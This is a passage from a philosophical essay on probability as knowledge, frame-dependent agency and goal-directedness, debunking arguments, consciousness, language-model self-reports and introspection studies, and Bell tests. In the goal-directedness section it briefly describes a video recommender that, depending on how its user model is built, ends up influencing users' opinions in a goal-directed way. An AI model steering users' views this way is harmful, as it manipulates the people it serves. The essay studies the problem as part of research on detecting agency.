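The first million digits of π are simple in this sense, because a short program can calculate them. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die are almost certainly complex in any ordinary language, but someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for that list. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they call a scientific theory simple. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, anyone can make a theory as short as they like by abbreviating it as *T*.

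The choice of language matters less than this trick suggests. For any two general-purpose languages *L* and *M*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c

The constant is at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If that program takes 10,000 bits, switching languages can change the roughly 3.3-million-bit complexity of the die's digits by no more than 0.3%. The complexity of a 50-bit string, however, could depend entirely on the choice of language. If Wentworth is right that many kinds of mind arrive at the same natural abstractions, the same things should often be simple in their different languages.

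### A coin with an unknown bias

For Jaynes, the main victim of the fallacy was probability. Suppose a coin favours one side by two to one, but you don't know which side. You have no reason to prefer either possibility, so your probability of heads is

½ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = ½

You toss the coin once and it lands heads. This was twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so you now think there is a ⅔ chance that it does. Your probability of heads on the next toss is

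⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 5/9

The coin hasn't changed, and a friend who knows the bias has said the same thing all along.

| What the person knows | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|
| Only that the coin favours one side two to one | 1/2 |
| The same, and one toss landed heads | 5/9 |
| The same, and two tosses landed heads | 3/5 |
| The same, and one toss landed each way | 1/2 |
| That the coin favours heads | 2/3 |
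| That the coin favours tails | 1/3 |

None of these people has made a mistake, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the coin is fair because you give heads a probability of ½, when you know it is biased.

Jaynes separated probabilities, which describe what someone knows, from frequencies, which people measure in the world. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, had reached a similar view decades earlier and defined probability by betting. In his definition, your probability for an event is the price in dollars at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. For a bet on heads, your price would be 50 cents before the first toss and about 56 cents after it, while your friend's would be 67 or 33 cents.

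The definition has some awkward cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large bet that you will sleep well tonight, which might keep you awake. It also mentions a man in Britain who, during the 1999 solar eclipse, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Defenders reply that your probability is the price you consider fair, whether or not you place the bet.

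Even if probability is a matter of opinion, some sets of opinions are unacceptable. If you would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar on tails, a bookmaker can sell you both for $1.20, pay out one dollar, and keep 20 cents however the coin lands. De Finetti required people to avoid such guaranteed losses and to update properly on new evidence, but otherwise let them start from any opinion. Jaynes was stricter and held that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Both views therefore make probability relative to something besides the event, which is a person for de Finetti and a body of information for Jaynes.

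Drawing balls from an urn shows why Jaynes refused to interpret probabilities as physical influences. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, four of them red, and someone draws two without putting the first back. Learning that the first ball was red lowers your probability that the second is red from 4/10 to 3/9, which could be attributed to the removal of a red ball. Learning only that the second ball was red also lowers your probability that the first was red from 4/10 to 3/9, though the second draw could not have affected the first.

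### Whether some probabilities belong to the world

An obvious objection is that the calculation for the coin used the numbers ⅔ and ⅓, which seem to describe the coin. Your friend says ⅔ because of how somebody weighted the metal.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought a die has a "would-be", a tendency to land in certain ways that resembles a person's habit. Karl Popper attributed this tendency, which he called a propensity, to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have compared propensities to Molière's dormitive virtue because calling something a propensity does little to explain what it is. Propensities also run in only one direction, so they can't account for every probability. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive test has no propensity to have come from a sick patient,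 even though doctors routinely calculate the probability that it did.

David Lewis, an American philosopher, avoided saying at the outset what a chance is and described what it does to a reasonable person's beliefs. His Principal Principle is

C(A | the chance of A is x) = x

where *C* is the person's degree of belief before any evidence comes in. Someone who learns that the chance of heads is ⅔ should believe in heads to degree ⅔. The principle has an exception for what Lewis called inadmissible evidence. If you have somehow already learned that the coin will land heads, you should be certain of it whatever the chance was. Your ½ is then your average over two possible chances, and Lewis could accept every number in the table while holding that ⅔ or ⅓ is also a fact about the world.

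De Finetti had an answer to this kind of objection. Before the first two tosses, you give two heads a probability of 5/18, two tails 5/18, and each of the mixed orders 4/18. You can state these probabilities without mentioning a bias, yet they imply that your probability of a second head after a first is 5/9. De Finetti proved that anyone who considers the order of results irrelevant, in sequences of any length, will bet exactly as if they were averaging over unknown biases. The "unknown chance" can therefore describe a pattern in your own opinions. This explains how people can talk about chances without believing in them, but not why the coin keeps landing heads about two-thirds of the time even if everyone who bets on it expects something else.

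A coin toss is also close to deterministic. Someone who knew the exact force, height and spin could predict how it would land, so ⅔ is not all there is to know about any particular toss. Lewis thought that chances between 0 and 1 can't exist in a deterministic world. Barry Loewer disagreed, using Lewis's own account of laws as the theorems of whichever theory best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. Such a theory might include a probability distribution over starting conditions because it adds a lot of information and little complexity. On that view, ⅔ summarises how the world's many slightly different tosses turn out. But relying on simplicity brings back the language problem. Lewis hoped that nature would be "kind" and that one theory would be best by any reasonable standard.

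Quantum mechanics is the hardest case for Jaynes. A radium atom has about a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years, and on the standard interpretation no further information would improve that forecast. Jaynes considered this claim a pure example of the second form of his fallacy. He argued that no experiment can prove that an event has no cause, only that nobody has found one, and that physicists who are sure there is no cause don't look for one.

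But in 1964 John Bell had found a way to test for a large class of causes. Two particles fly apart, and two experimenters each measure the spin of one of them along one of three directions 120° apart. Each result is "up" or "down". Whenever they choose the same direction, they get opposite results. The natural explanation is that the particles set out with prearranged answers, one for each direction. With three directions and only two possible answers, at least two of a particle's answers must match. So when the experimenters choose different directions at random, their results should be opposite at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics gives the probability that both get "up", when their directions differ by an angle θ, as

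½ sin²(θ/2)

For 120° this probability is 3/8. Two "down" results are equally likely, which leaves 1/4 for opposite results. Experiments on such pairs, including Alain Aspect's in the 1980s, have agreed with quantum mechanics.

Jaynes replied that Bell had confused inference with influence. One particle's result lets us infer something about the other without affecting it, just as the second ball drawn lets us infer something about the first. The reply fails because the urn contains prearranged answers. Someone with a full list of the order in which the balls come out would learn nothing more about the first draw from the second. The argument about the three directions rules out such a list for the particles, provided that neither measurement affects the other particle and the answers don't depend on which directions the experimenters will choose.

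Even so, the experiments don't prove that nature is indeterministic. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions and follow deterministic laws, though distant events can affect them instantly. Its probabilities come from a distribution over starting positions that nobody can know exactly. Jaynes's warning against concluding that there is no cause because we haven't found one therefore still holds, but the experiments count against his hope for a theory with only ordinary, local causes.

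According to the encyclopedia entry *Probability and Chance*, most philosophers now accept two kinds of probability, one about evidence or belief and one physical, connected by a principle such as Lewis's. This position is sensible, and the fallacy is still a fallacy under it, because the 5/9 describes your evidence rather than a property of the coin.

### Whether a thermostat wants a warm room

People disagree in a similar way about goals. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. One person says the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C, and another says it is only a switch.

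Daniel Dennett held that people can predict the same system in several ways. From the physical stance, they use the laws of physics to work out what its parts will do. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as its maker intended. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act on the beliefs and desires such an agent would have. The intentional stance is nearly indispensable for predicting a person or a chess program. It doesn't help with a thrown stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. Dennett called the thermostat about the simplest artifact for which the intentional stance works.

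In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that goals don't exist only in the observer's mind. He held that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a five-cell shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. An observer who knows this can predict where a glider will be after 400 steps without calculating the state of a single cell, as long as nothing gets in its way. An observer who can tolerate less error might prefer the slower, exact method, but anyone can use the shortcut. Dennett thought beliefs and desires were real in this way.

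Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. They give the two descriptions equal probability at the start and then compare how well each predicts the system's behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

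They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move; described as an agent, it tries to reach one of the balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 250 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by nearly a thousand to one. They also strongly favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When it moved randomly, the agent description had a probability of 8%.

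In another run, the triangle followed the walls, and the comparison again favored the device description. Orseau and colleagues note that a simple rule about turning explains the path, even though an observer might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls. They may be right, but the agent description included only balloons as goals, so the comparison never tested wall avoidance as a goal. The answer depends partly on which goals the observer thought to include.

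For the thermostat, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. In the general version of the method, a description of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the rule takes 20 bits, the goal takes 22, and both predict the thermostat perfectly. The odds are then about 4 to 1 that it is a device. In a language where the lengths are reversed, the odds are about 4 to 1 that it is an agent. Watching the thermostat for longer won't change the odds, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour. The complexity of a short description depends heavily on the language, so the choice of language determines whether the thermostat is more likely to be classed as a device or an agent.

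The language matters much less for AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without looking ahead. Its rule is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. McCarthy's theory gives the opposite answer for a program that never compares its options, so the two accounts measure different things.

### What happens if the heater starts to cool

A stone may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but nobody thinks it is trying to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that a method which looks only at actual behaviour can mistake such a stone for an agent. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for acting) if their actions affected the world differently.

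Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but on the ice it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to going left, its choice depended on where going right would lead. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

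Suppose someone rewires the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

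The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model leaves out what the mouse ultimately cares about but includes something that leads to it, the method labels that earlier thing as the goal. Similarly, a model that left out people's comfort could make room temperature look like the designers' final aim. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the related objection that the method finds an agent in the mouse example only when the model has separate variables for the rules behind each event, though the models with and without those variables describe essentially the same situation. The paper proposes measuring goal-directedness as a matter of degree, based on how accurately a goal predicts the system's behaviour.

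### Dependent on a frame, but measurable

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence is unavoidable. It starts from a standard account on which an agent has four properties, and argues that nobody can establish any of them without first making some choice. It calls the set of these choices a reference frame.

- An agent is separate from its surroundings. But the boundary of the thermostat could include the heater or leave it out, just as a person's stick may count as part of the person or not.
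- An agent is the source of its own actions. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't, while a bird flapping its wings is. Whether the thermostat starts the heating or the cold air does depends on the causal variables one chooses, as in Kenton's method.
- An agent has a goal. Yet any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the output "20°C" could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a stone could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a stone. One needs a further principle to exclude goals like these.
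- An agent adapts to what happens. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule never changes, so one must decide which kind of change counts.

If all four properties depend on a frame, so does agency. Abel and colleagues leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

They also call the choice of frame "arbitrary". Their arguments support this if it means that the thermostat alone doesn't determine the frame, but it doesn't follow that every frame is as good as any other. A quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of taste, as velocity does. A passenger walking forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Nobody has to decide which is the real speed, and everyone who measures in the same frame gets the same result. Physicists also have a rule for converting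 between frames, and they agree in every frame about whether the passenger walks into the door. The comparison with agency is limited because nobody has yet found such a rule for agency.

Agency can depend on a frame without every case being borderline. For the source of action and adaptivity, Abel and colleagues claim only that plausible frames disagree about some systems. The thermostat is one of them. A woman who lights a fire when the boiler fails and opens a window when the room gets too hot would count as an agent in nearly any frame that helps to predict what she does next. A stone would not count as an agent in any such frame. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by their power to predict or explain, which would exclude a frame in which the stone wishes to be taken for a stone.

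Anyone asking whether an AI system really has goals therefore has to specify the system and the test. "The system" might be a trained network, the network with its instructions and tools, or the network with its training process. By Kenton's definition, a learned policy that no longer changes is usually not an agent, though the process that trained it is. Some alignment researchers prefer to say "policy" instead of "agent". Language models don't fit neatly into this division between policy and training process, because they can adapt to a change described to them without further training. For example, a coding assistant can stop using the command for saving a file after reading that the command now deletes it. None of these tests can settle whether the assistant feels a desire. People who mean that by "really" are asking about consciousness, which may be one of Chalmers's bedrock concepts.

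Developers often need to answer a narrower question, such as whether a system that recommends videos is trying to change its users' opinions. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues considered a design meant to avoid this. The system would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on how the model is built. If developers train it on records of past clicks, it will reflect how people respond after recommendations have already influenced them. If people had responded differently to that influence, the system would have learned to recommend different videos. The system is therefore influencing users in a goal-directed way, even though a diagram of the design would look the same if the model had been built by a safer method.

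## Whether explaining a question shows it has no answer

Someone can explain correctly why a question feels open and still be wrong to conclude that it has no answer. That conclusion needs an argument of its own:

1. Some mental process makes people feel that a question has an answer.
2. The process would make them feel this whether or not the question had one.
3. So the feeling is no evidence that the question has an answer.
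4. So people should drop the question.

The first three steps form a debunking argument, an argument that a belief lacks support because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. A good example is the argument against the canals of Mars. In the late nineteenth century several observers drew Mars with networks of fine straight lines, and Percival Lowell concluded that its inhabitants had dug canals. In 1903 Edward Maunder and J. E. Evans reported an experiment in which schoolboys in Greenwich copied a picture of Mars from their seats. The picture had dots and patches of shading but no canals, yet many boys sitting at a middle distance drew lines.

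The experiment tested whether people would see canals where there were none, and they did. After that, an astronomer's impression of a line was poor evidence of a canal. But the boys' drawings didn't prove that Mars has no canals, let alone that the question was meaningless. The question had an answer, and the Mariner 4 spacecraft largely settled it in 1965, when its photographs showed craters and no canals.

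Whether a process would produce the feeling either way is also a matter of degree. Suppose that people get the feeling from 90% of questions that have an answer and from 30% of those that don't. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a particular question has an answer, and then gets the feeling, should become

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%

sure. If the feeling came from 85% of the questions without answers, the result would be only 51%. An explanation of the feeling doesn't supply either percentage. The feeling is decent evidence when someone wonders about a legless lizard, but it is much less clear what it is worth when the question is about Pluto or free will.

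### Causes and reasons

One objection is that the causes of a belief have nothing to do with its truth. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, a critic would still have to find fault with Marx's reasons. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail, but chemists accepted the ring because it fitted their experiments.

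But a person who chose a belief by tossing a coin should give it up on remembering the toss. Kahane explains the difference by splitting a debunking argument into two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process explains the belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it doesn't track the truth. The causal premise is more demanding than it looks, because the off-track process must leave no room for influences that do track the truth. If the disease merely got Marx thinking about alienation, and he then found good reasons for his view, the disease doesn't discredit it.

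The cause of a belief therefore matters most when the belief rests on intuition alone. If someone thinks there must be a further fact about free will only because it feels that way, explaining the feeling leaves them with no reason to think so. But the explanation doesn't answer van Inwagen's argument about the past and the laws of nature, which still has to be addressed on its merits.

Kahane also points out that a debunking argument can't show that a belief is false, and that both sides of a dispute may be open to such an argument. A person who declares a question meaningless may do so because they are bored with it.

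The philosopher Sharon Street used a debunking argument in 2006 against moral realism, the view that moral truths don't depend on what anyone values. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If it did so without regard to independent moral truths, it would be sheer luck if our values matched them. A realist could say that selection gave our ancestors an ability to detect moral truths, but Street thinks a better explanation is that certain values helped them survive and raise children. Street concludes that what people ought to do depends on what they value, which still leaves them reason to ask what they ought to do. A successful debunking argument can therefore change how we understand a question without giving us a reason to drop it.

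Such arguments are also hard to restrict to their intended targets. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save five. Joshua Greene attributes the reluctance to an evolved aversion to hands-on violence, and he and Peter Singer conclude that it deserves little weight in ethics. Kahane objects that evolution has influenced our values so widely that the argument, if it works, undermines far more than this one intuition.

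*Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) lists sixteen subjects where philosophers have used similar reasoning, including mathematics, colour and time. Every conviction comes from some process in a brain. For about 350 years mathematicians felt sure that Fermat's last theorem was either true or false. A psychologist could presumably have explained why they felt sure, but that explanation would have given Andrew Wiles no reason to stop working on his proof.

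### Explanations that leave out tables

A neuroscientist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing the signals that travel from your eyes through your brain. The explanation need not mention a table, and the same signals could occur without one, for instance if you were looking at a very good hologram. This is no reason to stop believing in tables. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, uses the example to separate several ways in which an explanation of a belief can be independent of what the belief is about:

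- **Descriptive independence:** the explanation doesn't mention the thing.
- **Modal independence:** the events in the explanation could happen without the thing.
- **Causal independence:** the thing plays no part in causing those events.
- **Constitutive independence:** the thing neither makes up anything in the explanation nor consists of it.

The neuroscientist's explanation of the belief in tables doesn't mention tables and could be true even if there were none. It doesn't undermine the belief, though, because tables normally cause the signals it describes. A physicist could explain the belief entirely in terms of atoms, again without the word "table", but some of those atoms would make up the table. Chalmers thinks that a debunking argument needs something like both causal and constitutive independence, meaning that the thing believed in neither causes nor makes up anything the explanation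 relies on.

The Greenwich drawings meet this requirement, since the picture had no canals that could have influenced the boys. Yudkowsky's explanation of the leftover question about Pluto meets it too, as long as the list of Pluto's properties is complete, because then nothing else about Pluto could be affecting the central unit. If the list left out a property, the lingering question might be a response to that property.

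### The meta-problem of consciousness

Consciousness is the hardest case because people disagree about whether experience helps cause their reports of it. In the 1990s Chalmers distinguished the "easy" problems of explaining what a mind does, such as learning and remembering, from the hard problem of explaining why any of this comes with experience. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. It is one of the easy problems, because saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, and scientists know what it would take to explain behaviour. A solution would be the kind of explanation Yudkowsky asks for.

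In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sketches an explanation of why consciousness seems hard to fit into physics. He describes a robot that learns about its surroundings through a camera and needs some fact to reason from. It can't be certain that there is a red cube ahead, because the lighting might be odd, and it can't start from the state of its circuits, because it may know nothing about them. Its designer could add an internal variable that takes a different value for each kind of input. The robot would treat that value as certain and use it to work out what is probably in front of the camera. It would then seem to know directly some facts that no physical description of the world implies. Even in a purely physical world, the robot could well be puzzled about how these facts fit into physics. Schwarz suggests that human brains process their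 input in this way, and hopes that this dissolves the hard problem of consciousness.

If such an account explains our beliefs about experience without appealing to experience, one can argue that those beliefs are unjustified. Illusionists go further and hold that experience, in the sense that creates the hard problem, only seems to exist.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. After a convincing display, we could revise physics, look for some ordinary force that thoughts might exert, or try to find out how the performer did the trick. Frankish recommends the third approach for consciousness. He thinks introspection gives us a simplified picture of complicated brain states, so they seem to have simple, private "feels". He borrows an illustration from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey,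 in which an ungainly real object, seen from exactly the right angle, looks like a Penrose triangle, a shape no solid object can have. People may be stuck at that angle when they look into their own minds. Frankish also argues that when something resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one viewpoint, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.

In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) traces the error to researchers' failure to ask "And then what happens?" once something enters consciousness. The eyes turn light into nerve signals, and no later stage turns these back into colours for an inner viewer. He expects that tracing what the signals cause, including people's conviction that they have inner colours, will take the hard problem apart piece by piece.

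Chalmers takes the debunking argument seriously and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. But he rejects illusionism because people feel pain. An illusionist can reply that illusionism predicts he will find this obvious. Chalmers agrees, and doesn't offer its obviousness as evidence. His evidence is the pain itself, which an account of why people say "it hurts" doesn't explain. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks what could justify this confidence once someone has explained away all our intuitions about consciousness. He thinks the answer would require some extravagant metaphysics.

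One reply is to deny that the explanation is independent of experience. The view Chalmers finds most promising is that consciousness plays a causal role in the processes that produce the reports. Experience would then support beliefs about experience in roughly the way tables support beliefs about tables. He admits he is still somewhat uneasy, because the structure of those processes seems to explain the reports, and if the same structure could exist without experience, the reports seem true only by luck. Yudkowsky made this objection much more rudely in 2008, writing that on Chalmers's theory the papers Chalmers writes are correct only by "a separate and additional miracle". Chalmers now thinks that neither realists nor illusionists have a satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity.

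In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White doubts that the meta-problem will help, because each of the main positions on consciousness can account for the puzzled reports, and we can't tell which account is correct without assuming one of the positions. This seems right about the debunking argument, at least. The argument is strong against the view that experience has no effects, because on that view people would report experience whether or not they had it. But if experience is a brain process that helps to cause the reports, explaining them gives us no more reason to doubt experience than explaining reports of a table gives us to doubt the table. Frankish considers that position unstable, since anyone who holds it still has to say what makes the process feel like anything. That demand is fair, but it is the hard problem again, which explaining the reports has not removed.

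### Reports from language models

Language models learn from human writing, much of it about pain, pleasure and what things feel like, so a model could describe experience fluently whether or not it had any. The debunking argument is about as strong in this case as in any, but it also applies when a model denies having experiences.

In the spring of 2026, *AI and Consciousness* (2026) asked several models "Are you conscious?" Gemini 3 Flash answered no and compared itself to a high-tech library. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 attempts, using stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". A neutral instruction about the format of the answer reversed a third of the verdicts. The paper argues that if we dismiss a model's claims of experience as a product of its training text, we can't treat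 its denials as honest reports, because that text makes denials likely too.

Developers also influence the answer deliberately. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, argues that the major companies train their models to deny having experiences or real preferences. In its published constitution for its models, Anthropic asks them to express uncertainty instead.

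Some researchers have tried to get past the answers that models are trained to give. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own cognitive activity. The models then reliably described experiences in the first person, whereas models primed only with ideas about consciousness nearly always denied having any. In a Llama model, weakening internal features associated with deception and role-play made such descriptions much more common, and strengthening those features made them rarer.

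Weakening the role-play features might simply make the model more likely to imitate text in which a speaker sincerely describes an inner life, so the result doesn't establish that the model claims experience when it is being honest. Berg and colleagues don't treat it as direct evidence of consciousness. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) manipulates such claims more directly. It uses 2,472 labelled examples to extract a direction in a model's internal activity that separates affirming consciousness from denying it, then adds that direction to change how the model describes itself. Experimenters can evidently strengthen or weaken these claims without knowing whether any experience changes with them.

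It is easier to test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by concept injection. An experimenter finds the pattern of activity that represents some concept, adds it to the model's activity, and asks whether the model notices anything unusual. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model given the pattern for text in capital letters mentioned an "overly intense, high-volume concept". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a concept is injected on only half the trials, so that a model that always answers yes gets no credit.

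Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's experiments, but even Opus 4.1 succeeded only about a fifth of the time under the best conditions. Results depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when the model was asked a plain question, its chance of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers first gave the model accurate information about how introspection might work in such systems, the chance after an injection rose to roughly 40%, with few extra false alarms.

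These experiments resemble the one in Greenwich. The researchers change the supposed cause, keep the question the same, and see whether the report changes. Some reports do depend on the state they describe, so models would not always say the same things whatever state they were in. But *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a study in which each model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. Nobody can run the injection test on "I am conscious", because nobody knows how to add or remove an experience while leaving everything else in place.

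Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a different test in 2017. Developers would keep an AI from learning what people have written about consciousness and see whether it came up with the same ideas. This would be very difficult with today's language models, because nearly all human writing contains hints about inner life. A positive result would suggest that the AI's puzzlement doesn't come only from imitation. It wouldn't prove that the AI had experiences, since Schwarz's robot would be puzzled too.

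### The feeling of being finished

If nobody else can check whether a person has dissolved a question, the reliability of that person's own sense of having finished matters a lot. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky writes that "when you're really done, you'll know you're done". He also warns that people can feel done too early, so on his view the feeling is necessary but not sufficient. Psychologists who study insight have measured how reliable a similar feeling is.

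Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) gave people puzzles and asked whether each solution had come to them suddenly or step by step. In one kind of puzzle, the solver sees three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and must find a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). Sudden solutions to word puzzles were correct 94% of the time, compared with 78% for step-by-step ones. For visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 63%. Salvi and colleagues think that an insight comes only when unconscious work on the puzzle is complete, while people who work step by step can guess when time is running out.

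This supports trusting insight, but the puzzles had right answers that the experimenters knew. Even so, more than a fifth of the sudden solutions to visual puzzles were wrong. Philosophers can rarely check their answers, so they have had little chance to learn when their insights mislead them.

Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) showed that the feeling can also make a claim seem truer when it comes from solving an unrelated problem. They asked 300 people to judge claims in which one word was scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Unscrambling "lithium" gives no evidence about the weight of metals, but people rated a claim as truer if they had solved its anagram, even when the claim was false. The effect was largest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when the solution came with an "aha".

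In 2022 the group reported a similar effect, in an experiment with 3,000 people, for broad claims about life, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. A second experiment with 1,564 people found it only when the claim and the insight came at the same moment. Something like this could happen to a reader of *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, though nobody seems to have tested it. The clever comparison of the two networks gives many readers a real insight into how a category might work. That insight could make the neighbouring claim, that nothing is left to ask, seem true without supporting it.

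The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the sense of understanding comes partly from overconfidence and from hindsight, which makes a result seem as if we could have predicted it. He concluded that a bad explanation can produce this sense and a good one may not. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, for example, presumably felt they understood the planets. Writing out the mechanism may be a partial remedy, since research on the illusion of explanatory depth shows that doing so lowers people's confidence in their understanding.

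Yudkowsky's claim that a finished dissolution leaves no doubt behind is also questionable. Some illusions persist after a complete explanation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has measured them. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that this person no longer wonders which line is longer, and that a dissolution only has to end the wondering.

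That distinction is hard to maintain for consciousness, because the lingering impression is that something remains unexplained. Frankish doesn't expect the belief that experience is illusory to change how it seems. If illusionism is true, applying Yudkowsky's test could therefore lead an illusionist to keep looking even with a complete and correct theory. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) does allow that the realist intuition may weaken if illusionist research goes well.

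### A question dismissed too early

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Particles might have further properties, later called hidden variables, that determine the result of each measurement in advance. Many physicists considered the question of whether such properties exist settled or pointless. John von Neumann had published a proof in 1932 that hidden variables were impossible. The philosopher Grete Hermann found a flaw in it within three years, but few people noticed. When David Bohm produced a working theory with hidden variables in 1952, it predicted the same results as the standard theory, so critics saw no reason to care. In a 1954 letter to Max Born, Wolfgang Pauli compared Einstein's questions to asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle.

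Pauli had a good case by the standard that Yudkowsky applied to the falling tree, since the two sides expected the same observations. He could also have explained why the question felt open. People grow up among cups and tables that have definite properties when nobody is looking, so they would expect electrons to have them too, whether or not electrons do. That debunking argument is sound, because experience with cups is poor evidence about electrons.

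But in 1964 Bell's argument about prearranged answers gave experimenters a difference to look for, at least for hidden variables that exclude influences between distant particles. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt turned it into a practical test in 1969. Their version uses two settings for each particle, with results *A* and *A′* for the first particle and *B* and *B′* for the second. Every result is +1 or −1. If the answers are prearranged, then for each pair

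AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

*B* and *B′* are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average can't be more than 2. Nobody can measure all four results on one pair, but experimenters can estimate the average of each product from different pairs. Quantum mechanics allows the total to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. Stuart Freedman and Clauser found a violation of Bell's limit in 1972, and Aspect's group measured about 2.70 in 1982. Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for such experiments.

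Einstein asked a good question, although his intuition turned out to be misleading. Physicists were right to discount the intuition, but those who dropped the question for that reason missed one of the most important discoveries about quantum mechanics.

The episode also counts against a test of meaning used by the logical positivists, the school Carnap belonged to. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that a sentence states a fact only if some possible observation would be relevant to its truth. The observation didn't have to be feasible yet. Nobody had seen the far side of the Moon, but a claim about mountains there was meaningful because people knew what observation would settle it.

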